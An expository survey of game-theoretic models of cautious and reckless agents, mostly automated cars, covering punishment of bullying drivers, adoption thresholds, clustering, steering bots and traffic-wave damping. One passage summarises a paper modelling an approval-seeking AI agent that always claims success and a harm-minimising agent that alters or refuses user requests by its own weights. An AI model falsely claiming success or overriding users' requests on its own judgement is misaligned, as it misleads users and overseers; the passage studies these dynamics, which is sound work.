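Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, studied a contest over a one-lane bridge. In a *Stackelberg* game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then picks the best response. Normally the leader looks for the strategy that earns it the most. In a Stackelberg punishment it does the same, but considers only strategies that hold the follower's earnings to a cap, θ. If π is the leader's strategy and *M*(π) the follower's best response, the leader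 chooses π to

maximise *V*<sub>leader</sub>(π, *M*(π)), subject to *V*<sub>follower</sub>(π, *M*(π)) ≤ θ.

The computation works backwards through a tree of possible moves. The rules fix both players' payoffs at each final position. Where the leader moves, it can obtain any pair of payoffs available further along, or a random mixture of them. Where the follower moves, the leader can obtain only pairs that the follower would accept, assuming that the leader makes every alternative as unattractive to the follower as possible. At the start of the tree, the program picks the pair within the cap that is best for the leader.

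On the bridge, the human driver earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds taken to cross. Under the computed strategy, the car yields if the cap is 12 cents or more, crosses first at full speed if it is between 10 and 12 cents, and crosses first but slowly if it is below 10 cents. With no cap, the most profitable strategy for the car is to go first every time, even out of turn, so a car that maximised its own earnings would exploit the human driver.

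Cooper and colleagues therefore gave the car a cooperative mode, in which it followed the right-of-way rules and backed off to avoid a collision. If the human driver forced it off the bridge when it had the right of way, or blocked it until time ran out, the car punished the driver in the next round. It capped the punishment at two cents, which meant blocking the bridge for 18 seconds. If the driver then behaved properly, the car cooperated again.

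In the online experiment, 18 people faced a car that was always cautious and 37 faced one that punished bullying. Each played 20 rounds. About 15% never bullied the car. All 16 people who bullied the cautious car did it again, compared with 17 of the 31 who bullied the punishing car, so punishment stopped nearly half of the bullies after one offence. One participant described how the punishing car "went agonizingly slow" after being bullied.

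The car also sounded its horn when a driver bullied it and throughout the punishment. In informal trials without the horn, participants did not understand why the car behaved as it did. The experiment can't separate the effect of the horn from that of the delay.

Based on the caps above, pushing in was worth about two cents, and the punishment cost eight to ten. Pushing in therefore stops paying once the chance of later meeting a car with a record of the offence exceeds 20% to 25%. In the experiment, that meeting was certain in every round but the last. On a road, a driver may never meet the same car again, but a fleet that shared its records could make it likely that anyone who lives nearby would meet a car with a record of the offence.

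### How conditional agents change what pays for others

The bridge experiment involved one car and one driver at a time, but *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) examined a whole population, whose members play in groups of five. Each player can put a dollar into a pot, which is multiplied by *r* and shared equally among all five. A player gets back *r*/5 from each dollar they contribute, so they lose money by contributing unless *r* is at least 5. Yet if all five contributed, everyone would gain at any *r* above 1.

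AI agents that always contribute make the pot bigger for contributors and free-riders alike. A player's own dollar still returns *r*/5, so the threshold stays at 5. In simulations with 1,024 players, the players evolved to contribute no more than they had without the agents. Total contributions rose only because the agents contributed. Letting players control the agents didn't help either, because the players evolved to keep their own money and have the agents contribute.

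The result changed when agents copied the player. Suppose that a fraction *m* of the other four group members are mimics. A player who contributes then brings in another 4*m* dollars, so contributing pays if

*r*(1 + 4*m*)/5 ≥ 1, or *r* ≥ 5/(1 + 4*m*).

If half of the others are mimics, the threshold falls from 5 to 1.67. If all of them are, it falls to 1 and the dilemma disappears.

Mimicry is more dangerous on a narrow street than when the choice is whether to contribute a dollar, because withholding a dollar injures nobody, while copying a reckless driver puts a second reckless car on the road. A driver facing a perfect mimic would do better to wait, losing five seconds instead of the 30 lost by going. But if the driver went anyway, by mistake or out of stubbornness, the mimic would go too.

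*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that are generous to everyone with agents that discriminate. It uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share of some money and a receiver accepts or rejects it. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. In the model, proposers offer either half or a tenth, and receivers either insist on half or accept as little as a tenth. The 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers tend to copy whoever earns more in their own role, while the AI agents keep to fixed rules.

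When people copy success very closely, AI proposers that always offer half do not establish fairness. Receivers get half from them whether or not they insist on it, and receivers who settle for less also collect the small offers from stingy human proposers. Insisting on half therefore never earns a receiver more, so human proposers can safely stay stingy. AI receivers that reject anything below half can establish fairness, but it takes about 58 of them.

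About eight discriminating AI proposers are enough. They make insisting on half profitable by offering half to receivers who insist on it and a tenth to everyone else. This treats undemanding receivers badly, and they are the ones who most resemble a car that always yields. Song and colleagues also assume that the agents know in advance what each receiver will accept.

The advantage of discriminating proposers is less dependable when conditions vary. Across many payoffs and strengths of selection, they produced almost permanent fairness in about 50% of the settings tested. The figure for unconditional agents was 88%, but those agents included strict receivers as well as generous proposers, so the two percentages do not directly compare types of proposer.

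### Drivers who adapt to the car

Engineers often design a self-driving car to stay safe whatever nearby human drivers do. *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans* (Zhang, AL-Sunni et al., AAAI 2023) models the long-term effects of this approach, called *worst-case safe control*. In the model, the car always yields, while human drivers gradually shift towards whatever has recently served them best and give little weight to rare crashes. If pushing ahead benefits drivers more than yielding, they eventually always push ahead.

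At a junction with stop signs, the crash risk is lowest when both parties are cautious, higher when one is aggressive, and highest when both are. In the model, there are about 81 crashes per 100,000 encounters when the self-driving car always yields and 90% of human drivers do too, and 109 once all the human drivers have learned to push ahead.

As a simple alternative, Zhang and colleagues propose a car that adjusts how often it yields to the behavior of the drivers around it. With these payoffs, human drivers do better by pushing if the car yields in more than about 74% of encounters, and by yielding if it yields in fewer. (The threshold was 80% for the street with the parked vans.) The car yields less often while many drivers push, and its rate approaches 74% as they become cooperative. The human drivers end up always yielding, and the crash rate settles at about 86 per 100,000.

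Always yielding was also riskier than necessary in ordinary lane changes, but it was the safest policy in two other situations. For example, on a narrow road under falling rocks, one party's aggression settles who goes first, so both spend less time in danger. The model may also exaggerate how aggressively drivers would behave, since most participants in Karpus and colleagues' game of chicken gave way even when pushing would have earned them more.

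The method does not meet the standard set by the queue-jumping example, because the car deliberately ignores its safety distance in about a quarter of encounters. It is reckless in those encounters, although it is cautious about the long-run number of crashes.

### Penalties from other drivers and the police

Penalties can also come from sources other than the cautious car. In *Effective Policies and Social Norms in the Presence of Driverless Cars*, a 2019 paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), Cabrales, Kendall and Sánchez tested such penalties on 326 people. In each round, participants chose to drive fast, drive slowly or let the car drive, which earned them £28, £14 or £7 respectively if they had no accident. Letting the car drive carried no accident risk, but for everyone else the risk rose with the group's average speed.

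One group faced a 25% chance of a £4 fine for driving fast. A second group faced the same chance of a fine, but participants set its size by paying £1 each to add £2.50 to it. A third group faced no fine but saw the fast option labelled "reckless" and the automated one "safe".

| Condition | Fast | Slow | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 46.7% | 19.7% | 33.6% |
| Loaded labels | 46.0% | 21.0% | 33.0% |
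| Fixed fine | 48.7% | 20.8% | 30.5% |
| Fine set by participants | 44.5% | 23.7% | 31.8% |

Only the fine set by participants significantly changed the pattern of choices. It did so even though people paid into it just 11% of the time, which made the average fine about £3, less than the fixed fine. Cabrales and colleagues suggest that people take a norm more seriously when they help to enforce it.

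However, the benefit was small. Some people gave up fast driving, but others switched from automated to slow driving, perhaps because fast drivers now worried them less. Average speed and total earnings did not improve. A later version of the study, Cabrales, Kendall and Sánchez's *The effectiveness of prosocial policies* (2022), includes the change of labels among the most effective policies, so the policies' ranking is not entirely settled.

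Fines imposed by an outside authority can work on real roads. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, followed more than a million cars through speed-camera records. After a ticket, the rate of speeding fell by a third and re-offending by 70%, while higher fines had little additional effect. These drivers had received a penalty, whereas many participants in the laboratory only faced the chance of one. If recordings from robotaxis led to tickets for queue-jumpers, the robotaxis might not need to block anyone's way.

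### Mistakes, bystanders and safety

Conditional rules depend on recognising who has behaved badly. Real agents will make mistakes, unlike the mimics in Hintze and Adami's model, which always copy the right action. But moderate errors would do limited damage. By the same arithmetic, if half of the group are mimics and each does the opposite of what it should 10% of the time, the threshold rises from 1.67 to 1.92, which is still far below 5.

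Punishment can deter bullying even when it hits innocent drivers so often that it would be hard to justify to them. Suppose that one driver in 20 bullies, and that a car correctly identifies 90% of bullies but also mistakes 10% of fair drivers for bullies. Bullying at the bridge would still leave a driver worse off on average, because it gains two cents but raises the chance of an eight-to-ten-cent penalty by 80 percentage points. But out of 1,000 drivers, the car would punish 45 bullies and 95 innocent people. Punishing only after two apparent offences in a row would reduce this to about 40 bullies and 10 innocent people if the errors were independent. They might not be, since a learner driver could look like a bully every time.

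Punishment also affects people outside the dispute. Blocking a real bridge for 18 seconds would delay the robotaxi's own passenger and everyone queuing behind the bully, and a car that crawls for no visible reason may get hit from behind. A milder penalty would be to cross first at normal speed in the next round. But at the bridge that would cost the bully only about a cent on average, so the robotaxi would have to do it for more than two rounds to cancel the bully's two-cent gain.

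The most serious objection is that a car may endanger people to discourage drivers from endangering them, as Zhang and colleagues' method does. Cooper and colleagues leave open how their punishment would work alongside a real car's built-in safety features. A designer can avoid the danger by letting past behaviour affect only who goes first and requiring the car always to brake for an imminent collision. The only penalties left would then be delay or a report to someone else. Local drivers who expect to meet the fleet again would have a reason to stay in the queue, but a visitor passing through once could still push in without penalty.

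## When cautious agents spread: the adoption threshold

A robotaxi that deters queue-jumpers loses less at each meeting than one that always yields, but it may still do worse than a reckless car. Whether cautious agents become more common depends on how well each kind does on average across everyone it meets. Four payoffs are enough to calculate this, and to work out when cautious agents can spread only if they already make up a large enough share of the population.

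### Four payoffs and a formula

A cautious agent gets *a* when it meets another cautious agent and *b* when it meets a reckless one. A reckless agent gets *c* from meeting a cautious agent and *d* from meeting another reckless one. If agents meet at random and a share *p* of them is cautious, a cautious agent averages *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* and a reckless one averages *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. The two do equally well when

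*p*(*a* − *c*) = (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*),

which gives

*p\** = (*d* − *b*)/((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)).

An agent gains *a* − *c* by being cautious among cautious agents and loses *d* − *b* by being cautious among reckless ones. The outcome depends on the signs of these two differences.

| Payoffs | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *a* > *c* and *b* > *d* | Caution spreads from any share | Caution pays against everyone |
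| *a* < *c* and *b* < *d* | Recklessness spreads from any share | Prisoner's dilemma |
| *a* < *c* and *b* > *d* | Both kinds persist, at *p\** | Hawk-dove |
| *a* > *c* and *b* < *d* | Caution spreads above *p\** and dies out below it | Stag hunt |

Only the last row contains an adoption threshold. The formula also gives a number for the hawk-dove game, which is −20/−25, or 80%, for the street with the parked vans. The population settles at that mix whether it starts above or below it, so 80% is not a minimum that it has to reach.

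For an example with a real threshold, suppose agents work in pairs on shared software projects, and each either tests its changes or skips the tests. Two agents that test get *a* = 3 each. An agent that tests while its partner does not gets *b* = 0, because the partner's errors still break the project. The partner gets *c* = 2, because it saves time and the other agent catches some of its errors. Two agents that skip the tests get *d* = 1 each. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 1), or 50%.

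When 40% of agents are cautious, cautious agents average 1.2 and reckless agents, which skip testing, average 1.4, so testing declines until no agent does it and every agent gets 1. When 60% are cautious, the averages are 1.8 and 1.6, so testing spreads until every agent gets 3. Both above and below the threshold, when a reckless agent meets a cautious one, the reckless agent gets 2 and the cautious agent gets 0. Caution can therefore spread even while reckless agents exploit it, if cautious agents meet each other often enough.

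### Meeting one's own kind

Random meeting is the least favourable assumption for a rare cautious agent, which then meets almost nobody like itself. Suppose instead that a fraction *r* of every agent's meetings are with its own kind and the rest are random. This is the simplest measure of assortment. A cautious agent now gets *a* for certain in a fraction *r* of its meetings, and a reckless agent gets *d*. Setting the new averages equal moves the threshold to

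*p\** − [*r*/(1 − *r*)] × (*a* − *d*)/((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)).

In the testing example, *r* = 0.2 lowers the threshold from 50% to 25%, and at *r* = 1/3 the threshold disappears. A rare cautious agent then gets 3 in a third of its meetings and nothing in the rest, so it averages 1, the same as reckless agents get from each other. With any more assortment, even a handful of cautious agents can spread. In general, the threshold disappears when *r* reaches (*d* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

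Assortment protects cautious agents from exploitation and leaves reckless agents with fewer cautious ones to exploit. On the street with the parked vans, it would raise the stable cautious share from 80% to 100% once *r* reached one sixth.

### A subsidy for automated cars

The payoffs that Bitar and colleagues assumed for automated and human-driven cars belong in the second row of the table. Automated cars are the cautious kind, with *a* = 0.05, *b* = −0.2, *c* = 0.35 and *d* = −0.15, so human drivers get a higher payoff whatever the share of automated cars. The difference grows from 0.05 when automated cars are rare to 0.30 when nearly every car is automated, because human drivers then mostly meet cars they can exploit.

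To help the automated cars, Bitar and colleagues first let them communicate, so that when two meet, both facilitate and each gets 0.3. Human drivers then lead automated cars by 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05 in meetings with an automated car and by −0.15 − (−0.20) = 0.05 in meetings with a human driver. The lead is therefore the same at every share of automated cars, and the denominator of the threshold formula is zero. A constant subsidy would not create a threshold, because automated cars would be ahead at every share if it exceeded 0.05 per meeting and at none if it were smaller.

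The paper's subsidy starts at about 0.11 per meeting, shrinks as automated cars become more common and stops when they make up half of the traffic. Automated cars earn more than human drivers until that point, after which human drivers again earn 0.05 more. The mix therefore settles at about 50%, where the paper's two payoff curves cross. A subsidy that fell in a straight line from 0.11 to zero at full automation would still be slightly more than 0.05 at the halfway point, so the cut-off affects where the mix settles more than the decline does.

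Bitar and colleagues call the automated cars' new strategy evolutionarily stable because automated cars get 0.41 from each other, while a human driver gets 0.35 from them. But the 0.41 includes the subsidy at its initial level. Once automated cars are common, the subsidy has ended and they get only 0.30 from each other, less than the human driver's 0.35, so human drivers could return. If the government withdrew the subsidy altogether, the automated share would shrink towards zero.

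A temporary incentive can have a permanent effect if there is a real threshold. In the testing example, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 per meeting would make testing the better choice even for the first agent to try it, and the subsidy could stop once more than half of the agents tested. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (2020) proves a similar result for a population stuck with a wasteful technology. Raising a tax slightly beyond a critical level and then cutting it to zero moves the population to the better technology, where it stays.

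The automated cars would have their own adoption threshold if each got more than 0.35 from meeting another. Such a meeting currently reduces each car's payoff by 0.2. If better coordination cut that loss to 0.05, each would get 0.45, and the threshold would be 0.05/(0.10 + 0.05), or one third of the traffic.

### Clusters of cars on a map

Cars mostly meet other cars from nearby. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Spatial Parameters in Modelling the Evolutionary Interaction* (Bitar, Watling and Romano, 2023) cites a federal report that found over 78% of trips in the United States are shorter than ten miles. The paper uses a simulation to test whether clustering could sustain automated cars that would die out in a well-mixed population.

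Their map is a grid of 50 by 50 regions, each dominated by automated or human-driven cars. In every round, one car from each region makes a random trip of six steps, meets the dominant kind of car at each step and returns home. Each region then adopts whichever kind has the highest payoff among the region and its eight neighbours. Payoffs accumulate over the rounds, so one bad trip does not cancel out a high total. Human-driven cars that never travel or change type surround the map.

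All cars push half of the time and give way half of the time, but when both push, a human driver always gets priority over an automated car. When the two meet, the automated car gets 0.025 on average and the human driver gets 0.325. Human drivers average 0.15 with each other, while automated cars average 0.3 with each other in a harsher scenario and 0.325 in a milder one. In a well-mixed population, human drivers would do better than automated cars at every automated share in the harsher scenario. In the milder one, their advantage would disappear only as the automated share reached 100%. By the assortment formula, a few automated cars could do as well as human drivers only if about 45% of their meetings were with each other in the harsher scenario, or 42% in the milder one.

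The 162 simulations started with automated cars in 1%, 5% or 10% of the regions and ran for 300 rounds. Bitar and colleagues varied the position of the starting cluster, the number of clusters and the *range*, which is how far from home an automated car's trip could end. Human drivers always had a range of four regions. The table shows the number of runs, out of nine, in which automated cars survived.

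| Starting condition | Harsher payoffs | Milder payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster in the centre | 3 | 6 |
| Cluster at an edge | 4 | 6 |
| Cluster in a corner | 6 | 6 |
| One cluster | 3 | 6 |
| Three clusters | 0 | 4 |
| Six clusters | 0 | 0 |
| Range of two regions | 6 | 7 |
| Range of four regions | 3 | 6 |
| Range of six regions | 1 | 6 |

Automated cars did best in one large cluster and on short trips, since both raise the chance that they meet each other. With the harsher payoffs, a single cluster that failed lasted 57 rounds on average, compared with 18 rounds for three clusters and 6 rounds for six. Placing the cluster in a corner helped because human drivers could enter from fewer sides. With the milder payoffs, the edge of the map limited growth, and clusters in the centre did marginally better.

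Clustering helped automated cars survive, but it did not lead them to take over the map. With the harsher payoffs and a starting share of 10%, the surviving populations ended at an average of 9% of the map when their range was two regions and 5% when it was four. With the milder payoffs, some populations grew, and the largest in the runs that tested cluster numbers reached 25%.

Bitar and colleagues estimate that a single cluster needs at least 40 regions to survive with the milder payoffs and a range of four, which explains why a 1% start, or 25 regions, failed under those conditions. Forty regions per cluster may not be enough when there are several clusters. All three runs failed when a 10% start was split into six clusters of about 42 regions each, and one of three runs survived when a 5% start was split into three clusters of the same size. The minimum also depends on range, since one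 population that started at 1% survived when its cars stayed within two regions of home.

Bitar and colleagues suggest that early deployments use fleets of automated shuttles on a circular route in a town centre, preferably where human drivers cannot pass through. Long-distance lorries might have to travel in closely coordinated groups. The model's payoffs are illustrative and do not come from traffic data. Its automated cars push as often as human drivers do, so the results describe cars that lose contests rather than avoid them.

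Clustering does not help cautious agents in every game. Bitar and colleagues cite a simulation in which doves formed clusters that hawks could not break into. They also cite a simulation of the snowdrift game, which has the same order of payoffs as hawk-dove, and there cooperators fared poorly because they clustered. An agent in that game does best when surrounded by the opposite type, so a reckless agent at the edge of a cautious cluster can earn more than any agent inside it. If agents copy their most successful neighbour, the cautious agents next to it will then become reckless. The assortment formula leaves this out because it compares averages across the whole population.

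### How software agents multiply

Agents that do well become more common through purchases and copying. Bitar and colleagues describe car models spreading through sales and driving styles through imitation. Software can also change through retraining, which has no close parallel among animals. When a developer rewards a model for what worked, the agent's disposition changes without the agent being replaced.

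*Both eyes open* (2023) applies the idea to AI companies. In its model, companies sometimes try a new strategy at random and otherwise imitate more successful peers. The paper defends this as a useful first approximation, partly because evolutionary game theory is closely related to reinforcement learning (training by reward).

The payoffs *a* to *d* mean something different in each case. For a buyer, the payoff is what the agent does for the buyer, so deleting a file from another team's cache does not lower it unless someone makes the buyer pay for the deletion. In training, the payoff is whatever the developer chose to score. An agent could therefore be above the adoption threshold for purchases and below it for retraining, or the reverse.

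The number of agents can also overstate the size of the population that evolves. A single software update may set the disposition of all 10,000 robotaxis in a fleet, in which case the fleet reflects one decision by one company. If five companies supply a whole market, the population that evolves may have only five members, and replicator dynamics, which assume a very large population, would describe it poorly.

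### Chance in small populations

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) describes two standard models of small populations. In a *Moran process*, agents with higher payoffs are more likely to produce a copy, which replaces a random member of the population. In a *Fermi process*, an agent with payoff *π*<sub>f</sub> looks at a random role model with payoff *π*<sub>r</sub> and copies it with probability

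1/(1 + e<sup>*λ*(*π*<sub>f</sub> − *π*<sub>r</sub>)</sup>),

where *λ* measures how strongly payoffs affect the decision. With *λ* = 1 and payoffs that differ by 0.2, the worse-off agent copies the better-off one 55% of the time, and the better-off agent copies the worse-off one 45% of the time. Many individual changes therefore go in the wrong direction, and in a small population a run of them can carry the cautious share across a threshold.

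The chance of this has an exact formula. Let *U*<sub>*j*</sub> be the lead in payoff that cautious agents have when *j* of the *N* agents are cautious. Let *P*<sub>0</sub> = 1 and *P*<sub>*i*</sub> = e<sup>−*λ*(*U*<sub>1</sub> + … + *U*<sub>*i*</sub>)</sup>. Starting from *k* cautious agents, the probability that caution takes over is

(*P*<sub>0</sub> + … + *P*<sub>*k*−1</sub>)/(*P*<sub>0</sub> + … + *P*<sub>*N*−1</sub>).

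The table applies this, with *λ* = 1, to the testing example, where the threshold is 50%. For simplicity, it uses average payoffs from random meetings, without correcting for the fact that agents do not meet themselves.

| Cautious agents at the start | Chance of takeover, 10 agents | Chance of takeover, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.4% | about 1 in 800 billion |
| 40% | 32% | 8% |
| 60% | 68% | 92% |

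The threshold is only a rough guide among ten agents but fairly reliable among 100, where a lone cautious agent has practically no chance of spreading its behavior. In this example, a lone reckless agent among cautious ones has equally poor odds, so caution is hard to displace once it is established.

As a baseline, if payoffs had no effect, each of *N* agents would have a 1/*N* chance that the whole population eventually copied its strategy. In 2004, Martin Nowak and colleagues published a simple rule for when a strategy has a better chance than this, in a paper whose method Han uses to model AI development races. When the population is large and payoffs affect choices only weakly, a lone cautious agent's chance is above 1/*N* if the adoption threshold is below one third.

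The fraction is one third because payoffs count for more at low shares, which every takeover has to pass through and where most attempts fail. The weight for a share *p* is proportional to 1 − *p*, and the average share under that weighting is one third. A lone cautious agent is therefore more likely to take over than it would be by luck if cautious agents earn more than reckless ones when they make up a third of the population. In the testing example they earn less at that point, which fits the lone agent's 2.4% chance in a population of ten, compared with 10% by luck. If two agents that test got 5 each instead of 3, the threshold would fall to 25% and the rule would favour caution.

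### A harm-minimising agent in a market

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) uses the same takeover formula to model a market with two AI agents. The approval-seeking agent does what users ask and always claims success. The harm-minimising agent considers how each request would affect the user and the community, and may change or refuse it. Users tend to switch to whichever agent seems more useful.

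Users at first believe the approval-seeking agent's claims and mistake the harm-minimising agent's deliberation for stalling. They correct these errors by talking to each other, but each user starts to take notice only when adoption of the harm-minimising agent passes that user's own level. The agent's perceived lead therefore grows with its share of users, which creates a threshold.

In one of the paper's settings, users initially overrate the approval-seeking agent by 1, and the other values are measured in that unit. The harm-minimising agent is worth 0.1 less to its user, but users value the harm it prevents at 1, so its net advantage is 0.9. Uninformed users also underrate it by 0.3, so it seems worse than its rival by 0.4. Informed users no longer underrate it and discount 0.8 of the rival's overstatement, so it seems better by 0.7. Averaged over all users, it seems better once about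 36% are informed. If half of users are informed by the time adoption reaches 40%, the critical adoption level is about 30% under one of the paper's curves.

Lewis-Sandy judges the agent's prospects by whether it is more likely to replace its rival than the reverse. When the lead rises linearly with adoption, as in the testing example, this requires a threshold below one half, which is easier to meet than the one-third rule.

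Even then, the change has to happen before the community uses up a shared pool of resources, such as computing power or patience, which every request depletes. Starting from a community that uses only the approval-seeking agent, the expected wait for a takeover grows exponentially with the number of users, for the same reason that a lone agent's chances fall so sharply between the two columns of the table above. The largest community that can change in time therefore grows only with the logarithm of the pool's size. The community must also have at least 1/(½ − *X\**) users, where *X\** is the critical level. With a critical level of 30%, the minimum is five users. Community size here means the number of independent sources of opinion, so a large community in which everyone repeats the same few stories counts as a small one.

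Passing the critical level does not guarantee less harm. The harm-minimising agent scores harm on four scales (greed, ego, aggression and deceit) and may weight them differently from the community. Lewis-Sandy imagines villagers who say they care most about honesty. The agent then refuses dishonest requests but grants greedy ones, which harm the village years later. The village becomes worse off even though the agent's own score keeps improving.

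In the model, this outcome is permanent. People learned to distrust the approval-seeking agent by comparing experiences, which they can't do once nobody uses it. An alternative introduced later starts at a disadvantage, just as a lone reckless agent does in a cautious population. The danger is limited to agents that are much more useful to their users than the rival, by about 0.8 on the scale above. A less useful agent with the wrong weights would fail to spread, and the harm from its rival would eventually become obvious. Real communities also have options the model leaves out, such as a regulator or a developer who changes the weights.

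A population that has passed a threshold can also fall back towards it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models people who can adopt a moral AI system as a visible commitment. Some of them are conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect others to. In the equilibrium with defensive adoption, people adopt the system only while conditional cooperators exceed a threshold share of the population. But above that threshold, material payoffs reduce the share of conditional cooperators towards it, and adoption falls to zero. In the testing example, by contrast, a population above the threshold moves further above it.

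### How many steering bots to deploy

An operator who cannot wait for cautious agents to spread may add some directly. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) calculates how many bots are enough to make cooperation spread among the ordinary members of a social network. The ordinary members play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and copy those who do well. The bots never change their behaviour, so their share stays where the operator sets it.

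In the simplest version, cooperating costs a player something and gives the neighbour a larger benefit. Let *q* be the cost divided by the benefit, and let each member have *k* neighbours. Without bots, cooperation has the advantage over defection only if *q* is less than 1/*k*. Otherwise, the operator needs a minimum share of bots that depends on what they do:

- bots that reward cooperators and withhold the reward from defectors: (*qk* − 1)/(*k* − 1)
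- neutral bots, which give nothing to anyone: (*qk* − 1)/(*q*(*k* − 1))

In the main simulations, 800 members and bots had four neighbours each and *q* was about 0.29. With these values, the formulas give a minimum of about 5% for bots that reward cooperation and 17% for neutral ones. Above the minimum, cooperators make up more than half of ordinary members in the long run.

Neutral bots promote cooperation by taking up places in the network. An ordinary member with a bot for a neighbour has fewer ordinary neighbours, so a cooperator is less exposed to defectors. A cluster at the edge of the map has a similar effect. But bots also separate cooperators from each other and from the defectors who might have copied them, so too many bots reduce cooperation. Cooperation peaked when bots made up roughly 40% to 50% of the network, and the peak came at a lower share for bots that reward cooperation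 than for neutral ones. As the bot share approaches 100%, the advantage of cooperation disappears.

The best result requires many more bots than the minimum needed to tip the balance. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern with bots run by language models, including bots that always cooperated and bots that punished defectors for a limited time. The formulas assume that payoffs influence choices only slightly and that bots occupy random positions. They become less accurate when bots outnumber ordinary members.

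### Cooperation in recorded lane changes

The payoffs in most of these models are assumptions. Chung and colleagues instead used payoffs estimated from recorded lane changes to simulate how cooperation between cars would evolve. They placed automated and human-driven cars on a 20-by-20 grid. At each step, the program picked one recorded situation at random, and every car played it with its neighbours, once as the car changing lanes and once as the car behind. Each car then compared its payoff with that of a neighbour of its own type and was more likely to copy the neighbour's behaviour if the neighbour had done better.

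The researchers set the share of automated cars at 20%, 50% and 80%. Overall cooperation rose at all three levels and was highest at 50%. At 80%, nearly all the automated cars ended up cooperating, but at 20% their cooperation rate hardly changed. Cooperation among human drivers rose most when they were the majority. Chung and colleagues attribute this to the copying rule, since a car with few neighbours of its own type has few to learn from.

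Mixing helped here, although it hurt automated cars in the simulations by Bitar and colleagues. When each car interacted with neighbours up to three cells away, all 20 runs ended in full cooperation. Occasionally shuffling the cars also increased cooperation. This is probably because few of the recorded lane changes were social dilemmas, so strangers could rarely exploit cooperators, and wider contact mainly helped cars learn which strategies worked best.

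These simulations tracked behaviour with a fixed share of each type, so they do not show whether automated cars would become more common. The recordings contained no meetings between two automated cars, so Chung and colleagues assumed that an automated car gets the same payoffs from another automated car as from a human driver. This assumption rules out the coordination that closed most of the gap in the subsidy example. Every run also began at the rates of cooperation in the recordings, 51% for automated cars and 42% for human drivers, so the simulations could not have revealed a threshold for cooperation below those levels.

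## Influence: how a few steady cars change the traffic around them

Cautious cars can change the traffic around them even if they never become more common. On a crowded motorway, a car that holds a steady speed steadies the cars behind it, even though their drivers' habits don't change. A short calculation gives the influence threshold for traffic jams, which is the share of steady cars needed to change the traffic as a whole. Researchers have also tested this on a closed track and on a public motorway.

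### How a traffic wave grows

Some traffic jams form without an accident, junction or roadworks. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier experiments in which drivers followed each other around a circular track with nothing in their way. After a while, some cars began stopping and starting, and the stoppage travelled backwards around the circle.

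In such a *stop-and-go wave*, each driver slows slightly more than the car ahead. When that car slows by 1 metre per second, the driver behind reacts a moment late. By then the gap has shrunk, and the driver has to slow by a little more than 1 metre per second to restore it. If every driver adds 5%, the 20th car behind the first slows by 2.7 metres per second. In traffic moving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the 48th stops.

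The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard *car-following model*, describes these reactions with one equation. It calculates a car's acceleration from its speed *v*, the gap *s* to the car ahead, and Δ*v*, the speed at which the car is closing that gap. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, write it as

acceleration = *a*[1 − (*v*/*v*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>δ</sup> − (*s\**/*s*)²],

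where the desired gap is *s\** = *s*<sub>0</sub> + *vT* + *v*Δ*v*/(2√(*ab*)). The last two terms of the desired gap together never fall below zero.

| Term | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| *v*<sub>0</sub> | Speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 30 m/s |
| *s*<sub>0</sub> | Smallest gap, when stationary | 2 m |
| *T* | Time gap the driver keeps to the car ahead | 1 s |
| *a* | Greatest acceleration | 0.55 m/s² |
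| *b* | Comfortable braking | 1.5 m/s² |
| δ | How abruptly acceleration fades near *v*<sub>0</sub> | 4 |

The car speeds up while it is slower than *v*<sub>0</sub> and has room, and brakes when the gap is too short. With the example values, a car in steady traffic at 10 metres per second keeps a gap of about 12 metres.

The same equation shows how much a driver amplifies a wave. Suppose that the speed of the car ahead rises and falls slightly, at a rate of ω radians per second. Let *f*<sub>gap</sub> be the acceleration that a driver adds for each extra metre of gap, and *f*<sub>ahead</sub> the acceleration added for each extra metre per second of the leading car's speed. Let *f*<sub>own</sub> be the acceleration lost for each extra metre per second of the driver's own speed. The swing in the follower's speed, divided by the swing in the leader's, is then

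√[(*f*<sub>gap</sub>² + *f*<sub>ahead</sub>²ω²)/((*f*<sub>gap</sub> − ω²)² + *f*<sub>own</sub>²ω²)].

In the example, the three sensitivities are 0.090, 0.498 and 0.592. The ratio peaks at 1.05, for waves that take about 38 seconds to pass. A driver who accelerates more readily amplifies waves less: raising *a* to 1 lowers the peak to about 1.016, and at 2 the driver no longer amplifies waves of any length. Whatever the values, very slow changes in speed pass through almost unaltered, because a car that keeps following another must eventually match its speed.

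### How many steady cars are enough

A wave shrinks as it passes through a line of cars if the product of their amplification factors is below one. Let *H* be the factor for each human driver, *G* the factor for each automated car, and *p* the share of automated cars. The condition is

*H*<sup>1−*p*</sup> × *G*<sup>*p*</sup> < 1, or *p* > ln *H*/(ln *H* − ln *G*).

If each human driver multiplies a wave by 1.05 and each automated car halves it, the threshold is 0.0488/(0.0488 + 0.6931), or about 6.6% of cars. One automated car in fifteen is enough, because the fourteen human drivers together multiply the wave by 1.98 and the automated car brings that down to 0.99.

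| Human factor | Automated factor 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 8.2% | 15.8% |
| 1.05 | 3.4% | 6.6% | 17.9% | 31.7% |
| 1.10 | 6.4% | 12.1% | 29.9% | 47.5% |

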